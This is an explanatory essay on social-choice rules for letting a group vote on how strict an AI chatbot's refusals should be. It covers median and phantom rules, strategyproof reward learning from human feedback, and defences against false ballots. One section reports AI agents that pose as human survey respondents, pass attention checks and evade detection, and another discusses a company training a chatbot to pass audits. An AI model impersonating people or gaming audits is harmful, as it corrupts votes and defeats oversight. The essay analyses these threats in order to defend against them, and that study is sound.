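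People who care a lot can also try to persuade the others before the vote. If the strict voters describe what happened at their hospitals, the 0.3 voter may come to prefer 0.5. The median then rises to 0.5, and she still has no reason to misreport her peak. The strict voters could exaggerate, but she can question them and check the facts, which she couldn't do with a number on a ballot.

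## Collecting the ballots: asking people or inferring their views

Under a phantom-voter rule, a voter who wants a strictness of 0.3 has no reason to report any other number, but the rule doesn't help her work out that she wants 0.3. Few people have a strictness value in mind before someone asks for one. Organisers can ask for a single number, show sample replies, accept a range or ask a series of yes/no questions. They can also skip the ballot and infer what people want from the chatbot replies they prefer.

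### A number, a sample or a few yes/no questions

Asking people for a number is quickest, and small inaccuracies do little harm. If people round their peaks to the nearest tenth, each ballot is off by at most 0.05. The outcome of any phantom median rule is also off by at most 0.05, because moving each real ballot by at most that much can't move the median any further.

A large typing error, however, can move the median more than the mean. If the voter at 0.1 types 1 by mistake, the panel's mean rises from 0.46 to 0.64, but its median jumps from 0.3 to 0.8. The median protects a group from outliers when many ballots lie near the middle, and this panel has none between 0.3 and 0.8. With evenly spaced phantoms, the outcome would rise only from 0.4 to 0.6. A simpler precaution is to show each voter the sample replies for the number she typed before she confirms it.

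She could also choose her favourite of the five sample levels. This is as safe as asking for a number if the five levels are the only possible outcomes.

Asking her to compare just two samples reveals much less. If she prefers 0.25 to 0.75, her peak must be below 0.75, but it needn't be below 0.5. A voter with a peak of 0.6 may choose 0.25 because she dislikes needless refusals more than risky answers.

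A better yes/no question is whether the chatbot should be stricter than a given sample, because the answer depends only on which side of the sample the voter's peak lies. The voter whose peak is 0.3 answers no at 0.5, yes at 0.25 and no at 0.375, which shows that her peak is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further question halves the interval, and seven questions in all narrow it to less than a hundredth of the scale. These questions only help one person fill in her ballot, whereas the ladder of votes decides the panel's setting.

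Later answers can't correct an early mistake. If the 0.3 voter wrongly answers yes to the first question and answers the rest correctly, her ballot ends up just above 0.5, and so does the panel's result. The organisers should show her the final value and let her change it.

### Reporting a range

Some voters will be equally happy with several settings. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* studies votes in which people report ranges from an ordered list of options, and introduces a family of *position-threshold rules* for combining them. At each level of the scale, every voter has a score:

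- 1 if her whole range is at or below the level
- 0 if her whole range is above it
- a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, if the level is in her range but isn't the top of it

The rule then picks the lowest level at which the average score reaches a threshold:

outcome = the lowest level x for which (total score at x) / n ≥ θ(x)

The threshold θ(x) is also fixed in advance and never rises from one level to the next. If each person reports a single level, every score is 0 or 1 and the rule is a phantom median rule.

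With every weight and every threshold at one-half, the result is the *endpoint-median rule*. It replaces each range with two ballots, one at each end, and takes the lower of the two middle ballots. Suppose the panel reports these ranges:

| Range | Score at 0 | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
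| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The average first reaches one-half at 0.5, which is in three of the five ranges. If all the weights were 1, only the lower end of each range would count, and the outcome would be 0.25. Whoever chooses the weights therefore has some of the phantom setter's power.

A good argument for one-half is that the endpoint-median rule is the only position-threshold rule that always meets two conditions. If more than half the voters report the same level as their only choice, the rule picks that level. If all the ranges overlap, it picks a level from the overlap.

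Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on what a voter's range means. Position-threshold rules are *robust*: if a voter drops the top or bottom level from her range, the outcome either stays the same or moves from the dropped level to the next one in her range. If the thresholds vary along the scale, only some weights make the rule robust, but weights that never fall from one level to the next always do. Every robust rule is strategyproof if each voter's range contains exactly the levels tied as her favorite.

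The rule isn't strategyproof if people report what they can tolerate. Suppose the third member likes 0.25 best and included 0.5 because she could live with it. If she reports 0.25 alone, the average score at 0.25 rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.25 wins, so she does better by hiding her willingness to compromise. Asking for people's minimum requirements for approving a system creates the same problem. The instructions should therefore ask for "all the settings you would be equally happy with" and avoid the word "acceptable". Some voters will still list settings they would merely settle for, as is natural in a negotiation, so organisers who worry about this can ask for a single favourite instead.

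### Low, medium or high

Surveys often offer only a few broad options. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, worked out how accurately one can estimate an average from such answers. Their example is a university that wants to predict how many applicants will accept its offers. An applicant may not know that her chance of accepting is 30 per cent, but she can probably say it is low.

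The obvious method is to divide the scale into k equal intervals and count each answer as the middle of its interval. With three intervals, the estimated average can be wrong by as much as 1/6 of the scale, when everyone's true view is at the lower edge of their interval or everyone's is at the upper edge. Adding people doesn't reduce this error, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

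Kahng and colleagues avoid this by giving each person slightly different options. With three options, "low" counts as 0, "medium" as 0.5 and "high" as 1. For each person, the organisers draw the boundary between low and medium at random between 0 and 0.5, and put the boundary between medium and high 0.5 above it. Someone whose true value is 0.3 has a 60 per cent chance of getting a lower boundary below 0.3, in which case she answers "medium" and counts as 0.5. Otherwise she answers "low" and counts as 0. The expected value of her answer is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her true value.

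Each person's count is still a poor estimate, but the errors are independent and largely cancel out. For n people and k options, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is at most:

1 / (2(k − 1)√n)

For a thousand people and three options, this is about 0.008. Kahng and colleagues prove that no method does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

The method doesn't suit a vote on strictness. It estimates the mean, so a voter who wants 0.8 would still gain by answering "high" whatever her boundaries. The word "strategyproof" in the title refers to payments that depend on what happens later. The university eventually learns whether an applicant enrols, and it could refund part of her application fee according to how well her answer matched what she did. No later event shows whether a voter really wanted 0.3. The method suits questions of fact better, such as how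 likely each hospital thinks it is to suffer an attack next year.

Kahng and colleagues leave open how well multiple-choice questions can estimate a median. Finding the interval that contains the median is easy if everyone has the same intervals. Three members of the panel would answer "low", so the median is below 1/3. But the organisers then have to turn "low" into a setting. If they use the middle of the interval, about 0.17, the 0.3 voter may gain by answering "medium", just as she could when a rule moved the median to the nearer end of a gap. The remedy is again to tell voters which settings the three answers stand for and ask which they like best.

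### Voters who are unsure

A voter who knows her peak only roughly gets a weaker but still useful guarantee. Suppose the middle voter is sure that her peak is between 0.25 and 0.4. Whatever the others report, a ballot outside that range can't serve her better than a ballot at the nearer end of it. If she reports 0.3 and later decides that she wanted 0.35, her mistake moved the outcome by at most 0.05.

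The value she should report within the range depends on how her losses grow as the threshold moves away from her true peak. If they are proportional to the distance, she should report the value she thinks is equally likely to be too low or too high. If they grow with the square of the distance, she should report the average of the possible peaks, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In both cases her preferences based on expected loss are single-peaked, so she doesn't need to consider how other people will vote.

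A voter may do better by lying when she is torn between distant settings, because her preferences can then have two peaks. She might want 0.2 if attackers can easily switch to another chatbot and 0.8 if they can't. If any setting far from the right one is about equally bad, she would prefer either 0.2 or 0.8, which might be right, to 0.5, which is wrong in both cases.

She might also learn from the other ballots, but she has to fill in her own before she sees them. If the strict voters know more about attacks than she does, their preference for 0.8 is evidence that she should want a higher setting too. Organisers can reduce both problems by publishing the evidence and letting people discuss it before they vote.

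Some people may have no peak to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that this often happens when people rate AI replies. They cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, form preferences on the spot from the context, and interpret the same question differently. They think these problems are especially common for the value judgements that matter most in AI alignment, and that developers should check what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them.

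The organisers of a strictness vote could run such a check by asking a trial group to vote twice, a few weeks apart, with different sample requests at each level. If many people move from 0.2 to 0.6 without having learned anything new, the ballots mostly reflect the samples, and no choice of phantoms can fix that.

### Will people be honest?

A strategyproof rule gives people no incentive to misreport their preferences, but they sometimes do so anyway. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her, yet participants in laboratory experiments often bid more. When the price instead rises in the open and bidders drop out one by one, most soon learn to drop out when the price reaches their true value. The incentives are essentially the same in both auctions, but they are much easier to see when the only decision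 is whether to stay in at the current price.

A median vote resembles the sealed auction in this respect. If the 0.3 voter reports honestly, the outcome could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the other ballots. If she reports 0, the outcome could still be 0, 0.2 or 1. To see that honesty is best, she has to compare her two possible ballots for each possible set of other ballots.

Economists call a lie an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible outcome is better than honesty's worst. A voter can spot such a lie without any idea of how the others will vote.

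The mean is obviously manipulable, because a voter can improve her worst case by misreporting. If the voter whose peak is 0.3 reports honestly, the mean of five ballots can be anything from 0.06 to 0.86. If she reports 0, it can be anything from 0 to 0.8. Assuming she cares only about distance from her peak, her worst case is 0.56 away if she is honest and 0.5 away if she reports 0.

With four voters, taking the midpoint of the two middle ballots is manipulable but not "obviously manipulable." The 0.3 voter in the earlier example gained by reporting 0.4. But whatever she reports, the other three can force the outcome to 0 or 1, so lying doesn't improve her worst case. It doesn't improve her best case either, because an honest ballot can already produce 0.3. She can find a lie that helps her only if she knows something about the other ballots.

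No lie is profitable under a phantom median rule, so none is an obvious manipulation. Voters may still bring habits from averages and haggling, where exaggeration works. Telling them that experts have proved the rule strategyproof asks them to take it on trust. It is better to describe the rule from one voter's point of view:

*The other ballots fix a range. You get the setting in that range that is closest to your number.*

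For the plain median with five voters, the range runs from the second-lowest to the third-lowest of the other four ballots. On the panel, each member faces these ranges:

| Voter's peak | Range fixed by the others | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

No voter can change her own range, so she may as well ask for what she wants. This also holds with phantoms, which count among the other ballots. With phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the middle voter's range is 0.4 to 0.6, and she gets 0.4.

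Organisers can test whether people believe this by holding a practice vote. They assign each participant a peak and pay her more the closer the outcome is to it. Since they know the peaks, they can count the honest ballots and compare the outcome with a benchmark. With the panel's peaks, the benchmark is 0.3 for the median. For the mean, it is 0.46 if everyone is honest and 0.40 if everyone exaggerates as much as theory predicts. A practice vote shows whether people understand the rule, but not whether they know their own peaks.

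Needless exaggeration often doesn't change the result. If the 0.1 voter reports 0 and the two strict voters report 1, the median is still 0.3. Only the middle voter can change the result by exaggerating. But the exaggerated ballots would make it impossible to calculate what other phantom placements would have produced.

### Ballots nobody cast

AI developers already collect judgements that look a little like ballots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, labellers compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to estimate a reward, a score for how good a reply is, and trains the model to produce replies with high scores. Labellers don't have to name a number, but those who disagree with each other have a reason to misreport their preferences.

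In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two labellers, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about caution. Reply A scores 0.5 on each, while Reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both labellers are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so a method that maximises the total chooses A.

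The first labeller now pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail. This lowers her reported value for A from 0.5 to 0, while her value for B stays at 0.75. B wins by 0.75 to 0.5, so she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the other labeller gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the group's welfare by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including her, but happens to accompany the reply she slightly prefers.

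### The price of a strategyproof method

If there are no limits on what labellers may want, preventing them from gaining by misreporting their preferences can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a fifth with five labellers.

The proof treats the training problem as an election between replies and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two replies. Suppose the method follows the first of five labellers, who values reply A at 1 and reply B at just under 1. The other four value A at about 0 and B at just under 1. The method picks A, which has a total value of about 1, even though B's total is nearly 5. A method that considers only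 two replies fails when both are worthless and a third is good. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to methods that use chance.

As in ordinary voting, restricting preferences can avoid the problem. One approach is to assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and caution, and that the model can adjust its average level of each feature independently. The second assumption is demanding, because a chatbot can't always give a fully detailed answer about explosives while being fully cautious.

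### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Under these assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking medians of labellers' estimated weights. Each labeller's estimate is a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of weights that makes their observed choices most probable.

1. For each labeller, estimate the weights from her comparisons. The model of choice allows for inconsistency. If reply A has reward a and reply B has reward b, she picks A with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b).
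2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are also plausible given the data. The more comparisons she has made, the smaller the set.
3. Pick one plausible list of weights for each labeller and take the median of each weight separately. Repeat for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favourable of those medians, and train the model to behave in the way with the highest score.

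The last, "pessimistic" step prevents the model from adopting a behaviour that looks excellent only because there is little data about it.

If the developer knew every labeller's reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With estimated weights it is approximately so. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting is:

gain ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

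Here d is the number of features, k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. The factor κ is large if the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the ways the model could end up behaving. She can't change κ by lying, because it depends on which replies she sees and not on which she picks. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons are enough.

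Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the welfare lost compared with the best possible model. One part of the loss comes from estimation error and shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. The other part comes from using medians instead of means and, in their analysis, shrinks as the number of labellers grows.

That second claim requires the population's median and mean to be close. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers put a weight of −1 on strictness and 40 put a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so a strict model gives the highest total welfare, but the median is −1, so the method trains a permissive one. Hiring ten thousand labellers from the same population wouldn't change this because, as in the hospital problem, the median ignores how strongly the minority feels.

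### With a single number to set

With one feature, the method doesn't return the median of people's peaks, despite its name. If a labeller's reward is a weight times strictness, she always wants more strictness when the weight is positive and less when it is negative, so she can't have a peak at an intermediate value such as 0.3.

Only the sign of the median weight then matters. If it is clearly positive, the model goes to the strict end of its range, and if it is clearly negative, it goes to the permissive end, so the method becomes a majority vote between the two extremes. If three panel members had negative weights and two had positive ones, strictness would go to 0, which nobody on the panel wants.

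One exception explains why labellers can still gain by lying. On a range from −1 to 1, if the plausible medians include both positive and negative values, either end could be wrong, so the cautious choice is the midpoint, 0.

Suppose four of five labellers have clear views, two on each side, so the fifth labeller's weight is the median. Her true weight is 0.1, a slight preference for strictness. When she compares a fully strict reply with a fully permissive one, she picks the strict reply only 55 per cent of the time. After 25 comparisons, the developer usually can't tell whether her weight is positive or negative, and the model ends up halfway between strict and permissive. If she instead picks the strict reply almost every time, her weight looks clearly positive and the model goes to the strict end, which she prefers.

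She gains only 0.1, because she hardly cares. A labeller with a strong preference would gain more from the strict end, but her honest choices already show that preference. More comparisons would also reveal the fifth labeller's slight preference and remove her reason to exaggerate. In this example, her lie even gives the model the direction she truly favours. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their welfare bound still holds when labellers exaggerate their preferences without reversing them.

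To infer ballots for a strictness vote, organisers would have to estimate each person's peak and feed the estimates into a phantom rule. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true peak, the outcome is within 0.05 of what a direct vote would have produced. But many statistical methods pull estimates towards the average when data are scarce. A voter who wants 0.9 might find that her honest comparisons produce a ballot of 0.7, which would give her a reason to choose as if she wanted 1.

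The organisers can avoid this by showing her the estimate of 0.7, with sample replies at that level, and letting her change it to 0.9 before it counts.

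## Fixing who votes, and the manipulation that remains

A phantom median rule gives nobody a reason to lie as long as the list of voters is fixed, each voter casts one ballot and the vote doesn't affect later ones. An online vote about a chatbot can break all three conditions, because people can cast extra ballots, stay away, let someone else vote for them or vote to influence next year's result. The company can also change the chatbot after the vote without changing the chosen number.

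### Who gets a ballot

Suppose the panel's three permissive members use the chatbot, while the two strict members protect hospital computers and don't use it. The 0.1 member also works in computer security. The median depends on who may vote:

| Who votes | Ballots | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five members | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Users only | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Security experts only | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
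| All five and two hospital patients | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One vote per country | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the three users live in one country and the strict members live in two others. Each country's value is the median of its voters' votes, and the result is the median of the three national values.

All five votes are strategyproof, so the choice among them should depend on whom the setting affects. A default that users can change mostly affects users, so it is reasonable to let only them vote. A floor is meant to protect outsiders, and if only users voted, they would decide how much risk other people bear. Experts know more about attacks, but they have no special right to decide how many needless refusals a safer chatbot is worth. They can help more by preparing the sample replies. One vote per country protects small countries, but it gives the panel's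 three users only a third of the votes.

Leaving out a group that makes up a share g of the voters can move the median only so far. The new median lies between these percentiles of the full list:

(1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2

Leaving out a group that makes up 10 per cent of voters can move the median to anywhere between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the original votes. For a group of 40 per cent, the range is the 30th to the 70th. Organisers can publish the median with each group left out, so that everyone can see how much the result depends on the list of voters.

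If anyone with an account can vote, campaigners will open accounts once they hear about the vote, so the cut-off date for eligibility should come before the announcement. Shapiro and Talmon include the member list in what a group can change only by supermajority, which makes it harder for a narrow majority to expel opponents or admit allies.

### False ballots

Adding two false ballots at 1 raises the panel's median from 0.3 to 0.8, because the median of seven ballots is the fourth when they are ranked in order. Two false ballots at 0.8 would have the same effect. Someone who controls several ballots does best to put them all at her peak, for the same reason that a voter with one ballot does. False ballots therefore look like sincere ones, and the organisers can't find them by searching for extreme numbers.

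How much damage can they do? Suppose the rule picks the ballot at percentile q, written as a share, and a share s of all ballots is false. If every false ballot is above the outcome, the ballots below it are all honest. They make up a share q of all ballots, which is q/(1 − s) of the honest ones. If every false ballot is below the outcome, only q − s of the ballots below it are honest. The outcome's percentile among the honest ballots is therefore between:

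(q − s)/(1 − s) and q/(1 − s)

| False share of ballots | Median lands between | 75th percentile lands between |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47th and 53rd | 74th and 79th |
| 10% | 44th and 56th | 72nd and 83rd |
| 20% | 38th and 63rd | 69th and 94th |
| 25% | 33rd and 67th | 67th and 100th |

An attacker who wants a stricter chatbot needs half of all ballots to fully control the median, but only a quarter to control a rule that picks the 75th percentile.

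A small change in percentile can still change strictness a lot if few honest ballots lie near the middle, as on the panel. The uniform phantom rule limits how far the setting itself can move. It chooses the highest setting y that at least a share y of the ballots support. If the honest ballots alone give y, at most a share y of honest voters want more than y. When a share s of all ballots are false, support for anything higher is at most s + (1 − s)y. The outcome can therefore rise by at most s(1 − y) and, by similar reasoning, fall by at most sy. On the panel, two false ballots at 1 raise it from 0.4 to 0.57.

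### Rules that ignore head counts

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can gain by casting extra ballots under other names. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, studied such rules for votes without payments. One is the target rule, which works like a phantom median rule with every phantom at one point, the target. The setting moves away from the target only if all the ballots are on one side of it. With a target of 0.5, the panel gets 0.5 however many extra ballots the 0.9 voter casts.

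This protection has a serious drawback. According to *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019), for any efficient false-name-proof rule there is another that every voter likes equally well and that ignores how many people share a peak. Under that second rule, a thousand ballots at 0.2 count the same as one ballot there.

False-name-proofness also protects only against manipulation by people who already have a ballot. With a target of 0.05, the panel's honest ballots give 0.1, but an outsider who adds one false ballot at 0 brings the outcome back to 0.05.

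### Extra votes for the status quo

A less drastic method keeps the head count and adds phantom votes for the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) proposed treating the status quo as an option in every vote, and Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, worked out how much protection the extra votes give. They want the outcome to be safe, meaning it always lies between the status quo and the median of all honest voters, including those who stay home. They also want the honest voters who take part to be able to get any setting they all agree on.

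Suppose the status quo is 0.5 and the panel faces two false ballots at 1. The organisers add two votes at 0.5, and the median of the nine ballots is 0.5. The false ballots block a move to 0.3 but don't raise the setting to 0.8. If the status quo were 0.25, the two added votes would be at 0.25 and the median would be 0.3, the honest result. If all five members wanted 0.1, they would have five of the nine ballots, so the median would be 0.1.

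With full turnout, the organisers need at least as many extra votes as there are false ballots, and the method works only if fewer than a third of the ballots are false. If they want to guard against 20 per cent of ballots being false, a move away from the status quo must win more than 60 per cent of the ballots cast.

Low turnout makes this harder. Let f be the share of false voters and a the share of honest people who stay away, both out of everyone on the list. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can meet both goals only under these conditions:

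- 3f + 2a < 1 if the people who stay away may all lean in one direction
- 3f + a < 1 if they are a random sample of the honest voters

The second condition again means that fewer than a third of the ballots cast are false. The first condition fails whenever half the people don't vote, even if nobody cheats. Turnout can be much lower than half. Meir and colleagues mention a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

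Extra votes don't protect against an attacker who wants to keep the current setting. If strictness is now 0.8, two extra votes and two false ballots at 0.8 keep it there, even if three of the five members want 0.3 or less. The developer usually chose the status quo, so it might welcome this attack.

### How serious is the threat from AI agents?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, and its operator could instruct it to shift a poll's results. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that finishing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks account histories and devices. One of these critics works for Prolific, which runs such a panel,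 and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how many respondents are machines vary widely by platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The most careful figures come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. When they first gave their tests to people in person, 2.4 per cent failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who pasted in answers.

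If every respondent who failed had cast a false ballot that pushed the median in the same direction, the median on the best platform would stay between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the honest ballots. On the worst platform, it could fall anywhere from the 15th to the 85th. Whether a vote on an AI policy is usable could therefore depend on how well the platform is run.

These figures come from surveys in which few people care about the result. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that people who use survey agents want to earn a few dollars. A vote that sets a company's safety policy would attract people with more at stake. An expert who knew all the tests used by Zhang and colleagues built an agent that they never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so anyone using it to earn money would have lost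 money. But a thousand false ballots at that price would cost $6,230, which is little for a company with millions of dollars at stake in the setting.

A ballot is also harder to check than a survey. The best single test in the study looked at how respondents typed, but a voter who enters one number hardly types at all. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking respondents which AI tools they used, but Westwood's agent always gave the human answer to questions designed to expose it. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, finds that removing bogus respondents generally improves a poll but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Organisers should therefore check identities before the vote rather than rely on spotting false ballots afterwards.

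Real voters may also ask a chatbot what to answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their survey records. They found AI help in 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. About half of these involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't screen. The problem is small now, but if thousands of voters asked the same chatbot how strict it should be, its suggestion could become the median.

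A separate sample can reveal false ballots that got through. Suppose the organisers visit 400 randomly chosen people from the list and ask for their peaks. If the online vote was sound, about half should want less than its result. A share above 55 per cent or below 45 per cent would be unlikely by chance. This check would usually detect false ballots if they made up 20 per cent of the vote and all pushed the result the same way, but not if they made up only 5 per cent.

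### People who stay away

Absent voters have the same effect as a group that the organisers left out. If the members who prefer 0.1 and 0.2 don't vote, the panel's median rises to 0.8. At a turnout of 7.5 per cent, the result could in principle lie anywhere from the 4th to the 96th percentile of the whole list.

People who lose little from a bad setting have the least reason to vote, as do people who have never heard of the chatbot, even if it puts them at risk. A single grading curve ensures that voting never hurts the voter, but it doesn't make voting worth the trouble when a million others vote.

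If the organisers pay a random sample of a few thousand people to take part and remind them repeatedly, the sample will often represent the public better than an open vote with a hundred times as many ballots. The organisers can then contact some of those who still didn't answer and compare their peaks with the result.

### Letting someone else vote

Delegation is another answer to low turnout. A few people, the proxies, announce their positions, and everyone else's vote goes to the nearest proxy. The rule then takes the median of the proxies' positions, weighted by the number of votes each holds. Bielous and Meir, in *Proxy Manipulation for Better Outcomes*, prove that followers still can't gain by lying, but proxies can.

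Suppose the 0.2 and 0.8 members are the panel's proxies. The 0.1 and 0.3 members are closer to 0.2, and the 0.9 member is closer to 0.8. The lower proxy has three votes, including her own, so the setting is 0.2. If the 0.8 proxy announces 0.39 instead, he is slightly closer than she is to the 0.3 member and gains that member's vote, which gives him three. The setting becomes 0.39, which he prefers to 0.2.

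The plain median prevents this because a voter who changes her ballot moves only her own vote, while a proxy who changes his position also moves the votes of the people he represents. Bielous and Meir show that some proxy can gain by lying exactly when there are proxies on both sides of the full electorate's median and none at it.

The 0.2 proxy can reply by moving to 0.25, and if both proxies keep making large enough moves towards the centre, the setting approaches 0.3, the median of all five peaks. But if their moves keep getting smaller, the setting may never get there. The result may even be worse than in a vote without delegation if the proxies know little about their followers. The organisers can check the result by asking a random sample of followers for their own peaks.

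### Groups that can see an opportunity

No group can gain by lying under a phantom median rule if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* studies the case where they aren't, and which lies a group could then recognise as useful without knowing how anyone else will vote. As with a single voter, a lie is obvious if it improves the best or the worst possible outcome, but all the group's members must agree on which good outcome it makes possible or which bad one it rules out.

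Suppose the 0.8 and 0.9 members think a half-strict filter gives false assurance, so they prefer 0.2 to 0.5. The 0.1 member also prefers 0.2 to 0.5. If these three vote honestly and the other two report 0.5, the setting is 0.5. If all three report 0.2 instead, the setting is 0.2 whatever the other two report.

The paper gives a formula for the largest group size at which a rule with phantoms still leaves no obvious lie:

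largest safe size = min(L, H, E + 1)

L is the number of phantoms on the two lowest levels of the scale, H the number on the two highest, and E the number exactly at the ends. The formula gives 2 for the panel's plain median and (n − 1)/2 for the plain median with any odd number of voters n. If the scale has at least four levels, no other phantom placement does better. The rule that requires four votes out of five for loosening is safe only against single voters.

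On a scale marked in tenths, phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a safe size of zero, so even one voter may have an obvious lie available. But her preferences would have to be strange, such as liking 0 best and 0.1 least. The result matters little unless a trial group shows that many people dislike the middle of the scale, in which case it is a reason to prefer the plain median.

### Votes that affect other votes

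A voter may report a false peak today to get a better result later. Suppose this year's setting becomes next year's status quo, and changing it then requires unanimity. The middle voter wants 0.3 this year but expects to want 0.5 from next year on. This year's setting lasts for one year and next year's for three.

If she reports 0.3, the setting will be 0.3 for all four years, because the others will still disagree about which way to move it. She loses nothing this year and 0.2 in each of the next three, for a total of 0.6. If she reports 0.5 now, she loses 0.2 this year and nothing afterwards. Phantoms at the status quo therefore protect a single vote against false ballots, but they also make each year's result affect the next vote. To prevent this, the organisers need a rule for next year that doesn't depend on this year's result or ballots.

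Two settings can also be linked within the same year. Shapiro and Talmon show that under their procedure, honest voting is safe in a single round on one number but not on two numbers chosen together. Voting on the questions one at a time doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the panel first votes on whether to require identity checks. Without them, the median strictness will be 0.3. With them, the two strict members would be content with 0.2, so the median would fall to 0.2. The member whose peak is 0.2 dislikes the checks as much as a setting 0.05 away from her peak, but she votes for them because the setting would be 0.1 away without them.

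The organisers can't tell this from her ballot, so they have to look for links between questions in advance, by asking a trial group whether their answers to one question would change with the result of another.

### Checking that the company carries out the result

A company can keep the official strictness setting at 0.3 while changing the classifier that decides what the chatbot refuses. The change may be a good-faith improvement, like Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier in August. An auditor should still measure the chatbot's behaviour, because that is what voters chose.

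At 0.3 on the illustrative strictness scale, the chatbot should refuse the riskiest fifth of high-risk requests. An auditor who sends 200 high-risk requests should therefore expect about 40 refusals. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, or 0.014 on the strictness scale, which is small enough to tell 0.3 from 0.35.

The auditor has to check that the refusals fall on the riskiest requests, because a chatbot that refused a random fifth of the requests would also pass a test based on the count alone. She should also test the other categories, since a company could meet the target for high-risk requests while blocking more harmless ones. Replies that leave out important parts and answers from a weaker model each need a separate count.

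The requests should be new each time, or the company could train the chatbot to pass. They should come from ordinary accounts in several countries and on several price plans, so that the company can't recognise the auditor or give some customers a different setting. The auditor should repeat the test after every change to the model, the classifier or the company's written rules. The chatbot's overall refusal rate is a poor substitute for this test, because it also changes when users ask different things.

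### A checklist for organisers

1. Fix the list of voters before announcing the vote, and say why each group is on it.
2. Check identities, and estimate how many false ballots could still get through.
3. If you add votes for the status quo, base their number on that estimate.
4. Look for later or linked votes that this result could influence.
5. Publish the result with each group left out.
6. Compare the result with a verified random sample that includes people who didn't vote.
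7. Have an outside auditor test the chatbot at launch and after every update.
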